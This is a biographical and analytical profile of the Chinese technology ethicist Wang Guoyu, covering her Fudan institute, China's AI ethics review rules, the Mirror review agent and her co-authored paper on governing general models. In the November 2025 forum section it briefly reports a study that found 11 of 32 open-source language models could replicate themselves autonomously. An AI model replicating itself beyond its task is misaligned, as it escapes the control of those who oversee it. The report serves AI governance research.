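# Wang Guoyu of Fudan University on technology ethics and AI governance

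## Wang Guoyu's career, the Fudan institute and its international exchanges

Wang Guoyu is a Chinese philosopher who works on technology ethics. She is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and directs the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which Fudan set up with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national body of scientific societies. Her work bears on AI governance because China relies on ethics committees as well as laws to regulate new technology, and Wang both writes about such committees and sits on several. Her institute also advises officials. According to its *Institute Overview*, its recommendations on regulating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have appeared in the publication *Reference for Policy Decision*, and the Ministry of Science and Technology has formally accepted the institute's ethical guidelines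 for AI in medicine. It is unclear how much of this advice became policy.

### Training in China and Germany

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984 and stayed on as a teaching assistant until 1989. From 1991 to 1997, according to the faculty page *Wang Guoyu* on the website of Fudan University's School of Philosophy, she studied at the Freie Universität Berlin for a master's degree in philosophy and German language and literature. In 1996, before finishing that degree, she took her first job after Fudan, as a lecturer at the Dalian University of Foreign Languages in north-east China, where she also headed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries.

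In 2002 Wang moved to Dalian University of Technology, in the same city, and that December she became deputy director of its center for German philosophy of technology. She later became its director. The university awarded her a doctorate in July 2007 under a joint arrangement with the University of Stuttgart, where she was a visiting professor from 2005 to 2008. She was already an associate professor when she received the doctorate, and she became a full professor five months later.

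Wang's connection with Germany continued in her research. Between 2009 and 2012 she had a grant from China's national social science fund to study the "theoretical foundations and social mechanisms" of German technology ethics, and in October 2018 Science Press in Beijing published her book *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany*. Both titles pair theory with mechanism, which fits the rest of her career, since she has put much of her effort into committees, review procedures and degree programs as well as philosophical argument. She has also translated a German environmental history, *Nature and Power*, into Chinese, and she advises the *Jahrbuch der Technikphilosophie*, a German yearbook for the philosophy of technology.

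Wang took up AI fairly late. From 2012 to 2018 she worked on a large project on the ethics of advanced technologies, and her edited books from the Dalian period onward include one on the safety of nanotechnology. She returned to Fudan as a professor in March 2016, though she kept her Dalian appointment until December 2017. At Fudan she led a national project on the ethics and regulation of precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances, and worked on the ethics of big data for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In December 2023 she received a Shanghai city grant for the ethics of brain-computer interfaces. Her newest national grant, from 2025, is again for bioethics. She thus came to AI from work on medicine and the German philosophy of technology rather than from computer science, and much of her and her institute's work on AI concerns hospitals and patients.

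### Three bodies at Fudan

Wang has led three bodies at Fudan with similar names. Her oldest directorship is at the Center for Biomedical Ethics, which she has headed since November 2016. It is less clear whether she still directs the Center for Applied Ethics. AI-HSS (2025), a humanities institute at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, gave her that title when it announced one of her lectures in December 2025. The Fudan institute's biography *Guoyu Wang* (2026), dated June 2026, does not mention the post, so she may have left it in between, or the biography may be incomplete. The institute is the third and newest body, and she now does most of her work on AI through it.

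In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive telling the country to strengthen the ethical governance of science and technology and asking for more research to support it. CAST and Fudan responded by setting up a joint institute, which they inaugurated on 13 November 2022. Wang has been its director from the start.

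The institute is small, with eight full-time researchers, five postdoctoral fellows, eleven doctoral students and two master's students, according to the overview. These figures are fairly recent, because the same page lists a 2025 event among the institute's achievements. The group works on AI ethics, biomedical ethics, the ethics of neurotechnology, and what the institute calls the digitalization of ethics. The last area presumably includes its digital ethics laboratory and the AI agent it has developed for ethics review.

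The institute publishes a journal, *Technoethics Inquiry*, with Wang as editor-in-chief. It also supports a professional master's degree in applied ethics, which studies moral questions in particular fields such as medicine or computing. Fudan's School of Philosophy runs the degree and has so far recruited three cohorts, preparing them for jobs in government, research institutions and technology companies. Institute staff are leading the compilation of two national textbooks, one on medical ethics and one introducing applied ethics. Teaching may prove to be the institute's most influential work, since graduates can go on to work in the organizations that have to apply ethics rules.

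The institute's Chinese partners include Huashan Hospital, Fudan's schools of life sciences and computer science, CAST's think tank (the National Academy of Innovation Strategy), and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds large AI models. Abroad, the institute works with the technical universities of Darmstadt and Delft and the universities of Munich, Amsterdam and Zurich.

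The institute has a national purpose as well as an academic one. On its page for postdoctoral applicants, *科技伦理与人类未来研究院博士后工作站* (2026), Fudan University describes the aim as an academic framework for technology ethics "with Chinese characteristics" that gives China a voice on global questions. The page lists Wang, Yin Jie and Yang Qingfeng as the three professors who supervise postdoctoral fellows. Yang, rather than Wang, led the institute's 2026 report on superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*.

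### Seats on ethics committees

Sources disagree about Wang's role in the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, the important body at the national level. In December 2025, AI-HSS called her a member of the full committee, both in its announcement and in its report on the lecture (2025). The institute's biography, from six months later, lists her as a member of the medical ethics subcommittee. An official membership list would settle the matter. Without one, the biography is the better guide because it is more recent, more specific and comes from her own workplace.

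The difference matters because the committee has separate subcommittees for AI, medicine and the life sciences. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily reported in *要不要给技术发展踩刹车* (2024) that the computer scientist Gao Wen headed the AI subcommittee and the physician Wang Chen the medical one, and that both also sat on the full committee. If the biography is right, Wang Guoyu's national seat gives her a formal say in medical ethics, which includes AI only where it is used in medicine. The seat she holds on AI in general is in Shanghai.

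| Body | What it does | Wang's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Medical ethics subcommittee, National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Covers medicine for the national committee, which guides and coordinates technology ethics across the country | Member |
| Shanghai Expert Committee on AI Ethics and Governance | Gives the city expert advice on AI ethics | Member |
| CAST Committee on Science and Technology Ethics for UN Consultative Affairs | Handles ethics questions in CAST's role as a non-governmental adviser to the United Nations | Vice chair |
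| National steering committee for applied ethics degrees | Guides the professional degree in applied ethics at universities nationwide | Chair |
| Professional ethics and academic integrity committee, China Computer Federation | Deals with professional conduct and research integrity in China's main computing society | Co-chair in December 2025; not in the June 2026 biography |

As of June 2026, Wang holds the first four seats and several others. She is vice chair of the ethics working committee of the Chinese Society for Cell Biology, and she sits on the supervisory committee of the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the academic advisory committee of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. The academy elected her to the advisory committee in 2024.

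Of Wang's posts, the one at the Computer Federation would bring her closest to working computer scientists, but it may have lapsed. It also appears in *Dean*, an undated profile from the institute, but not in the newer biography. The same is true of two other posts, which may also have lapsed. One is director of the ethics committee of a Shanghai-based international project on the human phenome (the body's measurable traits). The other is chair of the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature, the term Chinese universities use for the philosophy of science and technology. Wang no longer holds her administrative posts at Dalian, which included chair of the philosophy department and a deputy directorship of the research office.

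The 2022 directive also called for a national learned society for technology ethics. In December 2025 Wang was executive president of that society while it was still in preparation, a role that ended when the society was founded at Fudan on 27 November 2026. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who co-wrote a 2021 article with Wang about ethical order in the digital world. Mei expects the society to work on ethics norms and standards, advice and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). CAST supervises the society and Fudan houses its secretariat, according to another Xinhua report, Wen and Fan's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026). The same two organizations founded Wang's institute. Neither report mentions Wang, and it is not clear what position, if any, she holds in the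 society.

### International exchanges

The institute's most scholarly exchange was a conference called AI Ethics: A Cross-Cultural Dialogue, with participants from countries including the United States, Germany, Austria and Russia. In 2026 Springer published a book of the same title in its series on the philosophy of engineering and technology. Wang edited it with two philosophers of technology, the American Carl Mitcham and the German Alfred Nordmann, who have both been visiting fellows at the institute. In 2021 Wang published a reply to Mitcham's "suspicion" about the philosophy of technology.

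The book, which the institute's biography still listed as in press in June 2026, has since been published. The library record for one chapter, Coenen (2026), in *A Critique of the Western Understanding of Technology in the Age of AI*, shows online publication on 2 July, and the bookseller Wordery's page, *AI Ethics* (2026), gives 29 July as the hardback's publication date. The volume covers the ethics, epistemology, governance and policy of AI in self-contained chapters.

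Christopher Coenen, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe and has lectured at the institute, argues in the abstract of his chapter that Western talk about technology has long served to justify imperialism. He thinks overcoming certain Western ideologies of technology is crucial if people around the world are to adapt AI to their own values. His argument is far from anything a regulator could apply directly. Coenen is a German scholar criticizing the West in a book with a Chinese editor, so the sides in a cross-cultural dialogue need not follow nationality.

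The Sino-Swiss dialogues mixed scholarship with diplomacy. The institute has co-organized two of them with Swissnex in China, whose chief executive is also a consul and which belongs to Switzerland's official network for science and innovation. The second was titled "Tech & Ethics II", so the first was presumably part of Swissnex's Tech&Ethics program of 2024. Swissnex reported that a Swiss delegation of seven spent five days in China that year. They visited Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime and DiDi, held closed-door discussions with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the publisher CITIC Press, and joined a session on ethical governance at the Pujiang Innovation Forum. They also met researchers from Fudan, according to e2-news' *Researchers from Switzerland explore Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Governance in China*, which mentions the balance between privacy and security as a likely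 point of disagreement. Swissnex advertised the week as "more than just an academic exchange", but it promised dialogue between researchers, not negotiation between governments.

The 2025 dialogue, held at Fudan, was plainly academic. It brought together early- and mid-career scholars to discuss the life sciences. According to the program published by Swissnex, Wang and the head of Swissnex in China gave opening remarks, and six speakers then had fifteen minutes each. Cong Pang of Shanghai University asked whether informed consent in precision medicine should rest less on autonomy and more on trust. Yang Yu, from Wang's institute, spoke about patients whose sense of identity changes after they receive a brain-computer interface. Her colleague Xu Hanhui assessed how well large language models handle questions of reproductive ethics, measured against Chinese regulations. Speakers on the Swiss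 side included Jonathan Andrew, a human rights lawyer at the Geneva Academy, who discussed protecting vulnerable groups from misuse of neurotechnology. A 45-minute panel followed, then audience questions. The timetable left no time for drafting a common position. Earlier that day the Swiss visitors had been to Zhongshan Hospital, where, according to Swissnex's *Highlights from Tech&Ethics II on Life Sciences and Integrity*, AI takes over repetitive tasks while doctors still make the judgments and remain accountable.

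The institute's closest contact with policymakers was at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, a large annual meeting on science and innovation in Shanghai. The institute lists the forum's session on science and technology ethics among the events it has organized, but does not give a year. Speakers at the September 2024 session included Qiu Yong, a vice minister of science and technology, and the heads of all three subcommittees of the national ethics committee.

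They discussed when and how to regulate. Gao Wen said that some people want strict precautions now while others see no need yet to slow AI down. He proposed building an off switch into AI whichever side is right, much as a carmaker fits brakes first. Matthew Liao, a bioethicist at New York University, compared intervening early, when later risks are hard to predict, with intervening late, which means waiting for harm to appear. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argued that China need not copy the European Union's comprehensive AI law and should respond quickly to particular problems instead. The event was a public discussion, not a negotiation, and included people who help make Chinese policy and at least one foreign scholar. Wenhui Daily's account of the day mentions neither Wang nor the institute.

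None of these events was a dialogue on frontier AI safety, which concerns the risk that the most advanced models cause severe harm or escape human control. Chinese and Western scientists do hold such dialogues, the best known being the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Wang's biographies do not mention her taking part in any, although they are detailed enough to list three-month scholarships. She may still have received an invitation that they omit.

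In November 2025 the institute helped to organize a national forum on technology ethics at Fudan. Its account of the forum, *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025), covers a speech by the Fudan professor Yang Min, whose team had tested 32 open-source language models and found that 11 could replicate themselves autonomously. Yang called for governance across disciplines to keep AI controllable. Wang's contribution that morning was a conversation about education with Yuan Zhenguo of East China Normal University. They started from an experiment at Yuan's university, a call for papers with an AI as lead author, and discussed who is responsible for work that a person and a machine produce together.

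## Ethics review and responsible innovation

Responsible innovation means building ethical and social questions into research and design from the start, instead of answering for harm afterwards. In *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Wang (2024) argues that ethics committees help to bring this about.

Responsible innovation requires more than obeying the law. Legislators usually write rules for a technology after seeing it in use, so a developer can comply with every law and still release something harmful. Responsible innovation also differs from research integrity, which concerns honesty and means not inventing data or taking credit for other people's work. A scientist could report an experiment truthfully, break no law, and still have exposed patients to a risk they did not understand.

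Chinese policy makes similar distinctions, though not very sharply. The central directive of March 2022, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, lists "ethics first" and compliance with the law as separate requirements in the translation by Georgetown University's CSET (2025). Research integrity and ethics overlap more. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for Responsible Research Conduct* (2023) have chapters on citation, authorship and data management, and another on ethics review.

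### From the gene-edited babies to the AI rules of 2026

In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of human embryos, a practice China had already banned. The project led to the birth of three girls. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $412,000). His offenses included forging ethics approval documents, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. He Jiankui thus avoided China's existing ethics review, which could only stop research that committees knew about.

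Two earlier cases give Wang's view better support. Joy Zhang, who has lectured at Wang's institute, and her co-authors Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel describe both in Issues in Science and Technology (2023). In 2003 the Shanghai scientist Hui Zhen Sheng caused an outcry by creating human-rabbit embryos. Sheng had approval, but the authorities quickly banned such research in response to foreign criticism, and China lost its lead in the field. In 2015 Junjiu Huang faced similar criticism for editing embryos that could not have developed into babies, but the government asked bioethicists to investigate. They found that Huang had broken no rule, and the ministries accepted their advice. Ethical scrutiny had protected a controversial project from a political ban, although the scrutiny came from a special investigation, not a routine committee decision.

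After the He Jiankui case, the government put more weight on prevention. Under "ethics first", researchers must consider ethics throughout a project, "so as to achieve responsible innovation". In *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues describe this as a move from reacting to scandals to anticipating them. The Opinions made universities, hospitals and companies responsible for their own research ethics and required ethics committees in sensitive fields, including AI. They also allow the authorities to stop a violator's project, recover its funding and bar the person responsible from government-funded research for a time.

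Two sets of detailed rules followed in 2023. The February rules set uniform standards for research on humans at medical institutions, colleges and research institutes, Wang Xiaoyu reported in China Daily (*Ethics rules to safeguard human trials*, 2023). Chinese bioethicists and lawyers had asked the government to cover industry and other privately funded research as well, but Zhang and her co-authors write that the government ignored them. The scholars got more of what they wanted in September, when, according to the science ministry's notice (2023), ten bodies including CAST signed broader review measures.

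The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (2023) include companies among the organizations responsible for review. The measures cover research on people or their personal data, research on laboratory animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organization working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. In CSET's translation, the first article lists promoting responsible innovation among the aims.

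Ten Chinese government departments adopted trial measures specifically for AI ethics review on 20 March 2026 and published them on 3 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* (2026). CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which summarizes the 2025 draft, describes reviewers as checking both that AI does not endanger human lives and that it does not undermine the Party-led social order. These two aims may lead reviewers to require quite different things of the same system.

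The AI review system is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in provinces that host national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). Its tasks include helping organizations set up committees and exploring how to build service centers, which review projects for organizations that cannot do so themselves.

### Wang's three levels

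Wang gives her most general account of all this in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (Wang, 2023), which she submitted in December 2022, nine months after the Opinions. In the abstract, she argues that people use "ethical governance" to mean different things, and she distinguishes three.

At the first level, ethical problems are the object of governance. The authorities respond when frontier research violates ethics, as in the prosecution of He Jiankui. At the second level, ethics is the means of governance. Its norms guide and restrain research, as when a committee makes a scientist change a consent form. The third level concerns the quality of governance itself. Wang calls this good governance and wants both its process and its purpose to be responsible, to serve human well-being and to be open to moral justification.

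According to the summary printed with the 2024 article, Wang concludes that ethics review promotes responsible innovation. The three levels suggest how she might reach this conclusion. New research creates ethical problems, and punishing people afterwards comes too late for those already harmed, so ethical norms have to shape the research while scientists can still change it. Somebody must apply those norms to particular projects, and a committee can do that before work begins. If its members also ask whether the research is worth doing, and can justify their answer, review improves innovation as well as restraining it.

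This is a reconstruction, and its last step is the weakest. A committee has the power to block or change a project, which puts it securely at the second level, but that power doesn't ensure that its members use it well. They may check signatures without ever discussing the purpose of the research, in which case the third level is missing.

Wang's work on precision medicine helps to explain why she does not leave ethics to the individual scientist and patient. Precision medicine depends on gene sequencing and data sharing, so one person's treatment draws on information from many others. In the abstract of *Construction of Precision Medicine Ethics*, Tao Yingshi and Wang (2020) propose three principles: protecting privacy, building and sharing resources together, and taking joint responsibility for governance. Wang returns to sharing, shared responsibility and shared governance in a 2023 article.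 The 2020 paper's four practical measures are stronger ethics review, written norms, better training and better legislation, so Wang does not rely on review committees alone. However, when many people share responsibility for a mistake, it can be hard to hold any of them to account.

### A medical imaging project under review

Wang's institute has tried to turn these ideas into guidance that hospitals can use. At the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference it released a *Handbook of Ethics in AI-Assisted Medical Imaging*, which covers basic concepts, the underlying technology, clinical uses and working practice, according to the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. Its *Ethical Guidelines for AI in Medical Research and Clinical Practice* cover medicine more widely. The science ministry has formally accepted the guidelines, but this alone does not require hospitals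 to follow them; their obligations come from the review measures.

Suppose a radiologist at Huashan Hospital, a Fudan affiliate, wants to train a program to find early lung tumors. The radiologist has funding from a software company and plans to use 20,000 chest scans from the hospital's archive. The project needs review because it uses people's personal data, even though no patient will have to come back to the hospital.

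The radiologist starts at the hospital's medical research institute, which approves company-funded projects and checks their scientific merit, according to Huashan Hospital's guide to ethics applications (2026). Ethics staff can check the paperwork in the meantime. For the application, the AI measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), require the radiologist to describe the algorithm, the source of the data, the tests and the intended patients, assess the ethical risks, plan for emergencies, and sign a commitment to follow ethics and integrity rules.

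At least five committee members then meet and apply six criteria. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

| Criterion in the AI measures | What the committee might ask about the lung program |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Will earlier detection help enough patients to justify the false alarms? |
| Fairness | Do the scans include enough women, older people and patients from outside Shanghai? |
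| Controllability | Can a doctor overrule the program, and what happens if it fails? |
| Transparency | Will doctors know what the program looks for and where it tends to go wrong? |
| Accountability | Do the logs show which version of the program read each scan? |
| Privacy | Who can see the scans, and can the software company copy them? |

The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it after changes, or reject it. The Shanghai Municipal Health Commission's measures on hospital ethics review (2024) set a shorter limit of 15 working days for the lead hospital. The committee would probably ask for changes to this project. It might require a test on scans from a second hospital, since a program trained on one hospital's machines and patients may miss tumors elsewhere. The practical case for responsible innovation is that such a test is easy to arrange before training begins and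 expensive once hospitals have bought the product.

The radiologist would have three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee would normally check on the project at least once a year, and it could suspend the work if the risks changed.

The procedure also depends on what the program is allowed to do. If it only marks suspicious spots for a doctor to examine, the hospital committee's decision is probably final. If it clears patients without a doctor, it may count as a highly autonomous system with risks to health. Such systems are on a national list of projects that need a second review by a government-organized expert group, with follow-up about every six months. Developers who want to avoid this extra scrutiny have a reason to leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

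### The Mirror review agent

Much of the work on an application like this is comparing long documents with a growing body of rules. Wang's institute and computer scientists at Fudan built an AI agent, Mirror (一鉴), to help with this work and unveiled it in July 2025. Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) cites a surge in review work as a reason for the project.

Mirror regularly collects new laws and policies and arranges them in a knowledge graph that maps how the rules relate to each other. It divides an application into sections, finds the rules that apply to each, and checks whether the text complies. It then grades the risks and drafts a report with references to the original passages. Its language model is small, at 8 billion parameters, and hospitals can run it on their own computers so that patient data stays inside the hospital. With the lung project, Mirror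 might well flag a missing emergency plan. It is harder to judge whether earlier detection justifies the false alarms, and the committee members should do that themselves.

The second version of Mirror came out in July 2026 and can also answer questions during a review and check that an application is complete. *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (Fudan University, 2026) describes an expansion to six areas, including organ transplantation and medical devices. But the developers have calibrated the rules only for fundamental research and medical AI, and are still developing the other areas. Fudan presents Mirror as an assistant to committees, not a replacement for them.

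The published evidence that Mirror works is thin. Fudan claims that the first version reviewed applications more accurately than leading Chinese open models and advanced foreign closed ones, but its announcement gives no scores and does not describe the test. "World's first" is also the developers' own claim. Fudan and its affiliated Zhongshan Hospital have piloted the system, and Fudan reports high praise from ethics experts. Zhongshan also helped calibrate the rules and validate the system, so its experience is not an independent check. A better test would be to give Mirror applications that outside committees had already judged and count the risks it missed. It would also be useful to test whether busy reviewers read an application less carefully when they have a neat draft report.

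### Do the committees work?

Most committees belong to the organization whose research they review, which may compromise their independence. A hospital that wants a grant or a company that wants to launch a product appoints and pays for the people who can reject its project. The Opinions direct organizations to let their committees work independently, but also give those organizations the main responsibility for investigating their own violations. The AI measures partly address this problem by barring a service center from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, and by requiring the expert groups for high-risk work to come from outside the organization. Most ordinary projects never reach these expert groups, and AI services that already need registration or government approval can skip them if regulators consider ethics as part of that process.

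Expertise is also a problem, especially with AI. Hu Lanlan and colleagues (2025), at a military hospital in Chongqing, examined the difficulties of reviewing medical AI and concluded that committees should bring in software engineers and computer scientists. The 2026 measures now require AI expertise on every AI committee. Finding enough qualified people will be difficult, most of all for small companies. The measures provide for extra help for these companies, which 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, presents as a way to cut their compliance costs.

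Many Chinese universities may barely have begun ethics review outside medicine. Dan Li's *Ethical Governance in Chinese Universities* covers medical research and fields such as psychology and education at 42 comprehensive universities in China's "Double First-Class" program for leading institutions. Reportedly, only 12 of the 42 (28.6%) explicitly required ethics review in non-medical fields. A university may review such research without a written rule, or have a rule and ignore it, so the figure is only a rough guide to practice. Still, these are among the country's best-supported universities, and the rest are unlikely to be doing better. Wang's claim is about responsible research in general, but the institute's practical work is mostly in medicine, where ethics review is oldest.

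Ethics washing, or ethical talk without changed conduct, is a more basic objection because it would apply even if every university had a well-staffed committee. Yang Jin and Du Yanyong distinguish two sides of it in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a hypocritical motive and a false result. Ethics review could suffer from either. A company might set up a committee only to satisfy regulators, or sincere members might approve every project because nobody has told them what to look for. Xu and colleagues complain that some of China's policies on medical research remain vague and give unclear guidance on how to carry them out.

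Wang's third level offers a partial reply. If governance is good only when its process and purpose are morally justifiable, then a committee that exists for show fails by her standard. This lets her condemn ethics washing, but it does not help anyone detect it. To detect it, researchers would need to know how often committees reject projects or demand changes, and whether scientists comply. Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University argues in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that the field's traditional focus on norms gives little guidance for governing in practice, and calls for more surveys, case studies and experiments. Some of the data for such studies should soon exist, because AI committees must file annual reports on a national platform, but the AI measures do not require anyone to publish the reports.

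## Governing general-purpose AI models and long-term risk

In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wang and two researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022), a paper on the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They argue that such systems come between people and the world, and that outsiders should help to judge them. Teng Yan is the first author and Wang Guoyu the corresponding author. The laboratory, itself a developer, employed Teng and the third author, Wang Yingchun, and helped to pay for the research.

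A general model is a large AI model that developers train once on a huge body of data and then adapt to many tasks. Previously, they usually built a separate model for each task, and each one needed its own data and a lot of manual work. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. By February 2022, more than 320 apps used GPT-3. Those models are long obsolete, but the paper's argument depends more on how developers build and share general models than on what models could do in 2022.

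### How general models cause harm

Teng and colleagues start from two core traits, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a model's abilities arise during training without anyone designing them. They compare it to ice melting, where a gradual change suddenly produces a different state. Adding parameters can similarly give a model an ability that smaller versions lacked, along with a new risk, so harm is hard to foresee. Homogenization means that developers use the same network design for text, images, video and protein structures, and build many products on the same model. Any improvement or defect in that model then reaches every product built on it.

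The paper traces the harms to algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms can fail because a model learns statistical links rather than the features a person would look for. In 2015 Google researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image model confidently classified it as a gibbon. OpenAI found that its own vision model classified a green apple as an iPod, with 99.7% confidence, after someone stuck an "iPod" label on it. Rare events cause similar failures. Driving through a green light is usually safe, but a single overall safety score doesn't show whether a system can cope when another car runs the red. Such errors matter far more in a hospital or a court than in a board game. They are also hard to audit, because nobody can fully explain how a deep neural network reached its answer.

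Training data can introduce prejudice, abuse and private information into a model. When OpenAI tested its CLIP model on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Text from the web also contains names, addresses and medical details. If a developer uses this information unlawfully, every product built on the model has the same problem.

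Computing power matters because of the energy it uses. Estimates cited in the paper put the emissions from training a language model at 0.012 to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and running models can use more energy than training them. Teng and colleagues treat this as a question of justice, since rich countries get most of the benefit while poorer countries and later generations suffer more from the warming.

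### The mirror effect and the transparency problem

This list of harms is fairly standard, though early for a Chinese policy journal. The more original part of the paper borrows from Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology who described four ways a technology can stand between a person and the world.

| Relation | Ihde's scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (person–technology) → world | Glasses, which the wearer looks through |
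| Hermeneutic (interpretive) | person → (technology–world) | A dashboard, which the driver reads to learn about the car |
| Alterity (otherness) | person → technology (–world) | An AI system that a person deals with as if it were someone else |
| Background | person → (technology/world) | Heating, which people notice only when it fails |

Teng and colleagues replace "technology" with "model (data)", so the formula becomes "person–model (data)–world". Data belongs in it because a general model gets its knowledge of the world from its training data. Someone who asks a model about nurses or Nigeria learns what the data contained on the subject, much as a driver learns the speed from a dial.

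The mirror effect follows from the hermeneutic relation. If "bread and jam" appears often in the training text, a model will complete "bread and" with "jam". It will repeat a common insult about an ethnic group in the same way, because it learns only which words go together. People also chose the sources of the data and defined its categories, so even a model that reflects the data faithfully reflects only part of the world. Those who rely on the model may then mistake the selected data for a full picture of the world, and old prejudices can become harder to remove.

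The transparency problem comes from embodiment. A person who thinks or works through a model, as a short-sighted person sees through glasses, has to be able to trust it. Teng and colleagues argue that this trust requires being able to understand how the model gets from input to output. They point out that we normally trust speakers only if they know what they are talking about, whereas a model provides correlation instead of causal understanding.

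This use of Ihde is a little strained. Glasses are transparent in his sense because the wearer stops noticing them, which requires no knowledge of optics. A fluent chatbot may be transparent in that way while its workings remain obscure. The two kinds of transparency can conflict, since people have less reason to inspect a tool they have stopped noticing. The paper would be stronger if it distinguished the two.

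### What a toxicity score leaves out

Developers try to improve a model by cleaning its training data, or by training the finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. For cleaning, many used Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is. The scores are based on human ratings, so a comment that six out of ten raters flag as toxic scores 0.6.

Suppose ten raters judge two comments, "only an idiot would think that" and "I know where your daughter goes to school". If six raters flag each comment, both score 0.6, although the first is a mild insult and the second a serious threat. If nine raters recognize the insult but four miss the threat, the insult scores 0.9 and the threat 0.6. A developer who deletes everything above 0.7 would then remove the insult and train the model on the threat.

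The score measures how many people object to a comment, not how bad it is. Teng and colleagues add that raters from one culture may flag what another finds harmless, so the score also depends on who the raters are. They call for a graded scale guided by ethical theory but do not supply one. A simple version would multiply the share of raters who object by a severity from 1 to 5. With the insult at 1 and the threat at 5, the scores become 0.9 and 2.0, which correctly ranks the threat as worse. But someone still has to decide that a threat is five times as bad as an insult, and a survey of raters cannot settle that alone.

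### Outside review of general models

In 2022 the leading developers mostly reviewed themselves. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, to learn how people might misuse it. It also examined every proposed use of early versions of GPT-3 and could stop harmful ones. Teng and colleagues accept that these steps reduced risk, but argue that when a provider alone reviews uses of its own model, the review is less effective and users are more exposed. Their argument is stronger because the provider also earns money from the uses it approves.

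They propose that governance be open, cover the whole process and build in values. Openness requires interdisciplinary ethics committees, published review rules, a fair division of decision-making power, and third-party review. Reviewers should examine how a model affects particular groups in particular places, because good average results can hide failures for people with unusual needs. Covering the whole process means training researchers and users in ethics and checking a model before and after developers adapt it. To build in values, they recommend responsible innovation and value-sensitive design, a method of identifying the values a technology affects and designing for them throughout its development.

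The proposal is sensible but leaves out the details that would decide whether it works, such as who would pay the third parties and whether they could block a release. It also leaves open whether they could examine the training data and the model itself, and they would not be very independent if they saw only what the developer chose to show them.

Wang has published two related articles in the same journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. The 2022 paper cites the first, *Constructing Ethical Order of Digital World* (2021, with Mei Hong), for the point that privacy is one of the main ethical problems of a digitalized world. The second, from 2024, has Shi J. as first author and Wang as corresponding author, according to the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. It discusses how to identify and govern the risks of large models using ESG, the environmental,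 social and governance criteria that investors use to judge companies. The harms in the 2022 paper fit these categories well: emissions are environmental, bias and privacy are social, and self-review is a governance problem. ESG could also give companies a financial reason to act. Its usual weakness is that a single rating can let good results on energy make up for bad ones on privacy.

### Models that reason and act

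The mirror account suited the language models of 2022, which mainly continued a text in a likely way, but it fits current models less well. Developers now also train models by rewarding working solutions to problems in mathematics and programming, regardless of how often people have written those solutions. A model that finds a new proof is not reflecting a common pattern in its data. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, can also use information from outside their training, for example when they look up today's news or run a program and correct their own mistakes.

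The mirror account still explains a good deal. Current models learn most of what they know from human text, and becoming good at algebra does not remove a model's prejudice about nurses or Nigerians. But an agent can also delete files, send money or sign a contract, and the comparison to a mirror does not cover these actions. Cleaning the training data would not be enough to prevent the harm they can cause.

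The first half of the paper has aged better. Emergence already implied that a model could do more than one would expect from its data, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a mirror. Homogenization matters more when thousands of agents run on one model and share its faults. Ihde's scheme can also describe agents, through two relations that Teng and colleagues make little use of. Alterity fits an agent that a person instructs and argues with, and the background relation fits one that works unattended until something breaks. But Ihde's arrows start from a person, and describing an agent requires an arrow from the model to the world.

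### Wang and Yang on superintelligence

Wang appears to have published no statement, in Chinese or English, on superintelligence or on AI escaping human control. However, the institute lists only a selection of her publications, and she may have discussed these subjects in lectures or interviews. The 2022 paper comes closest, as it warns of unexpected abilities and says that humans must play a larger part "in the loop". It also cites the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, but on reliability and emergence, not on loss of control.

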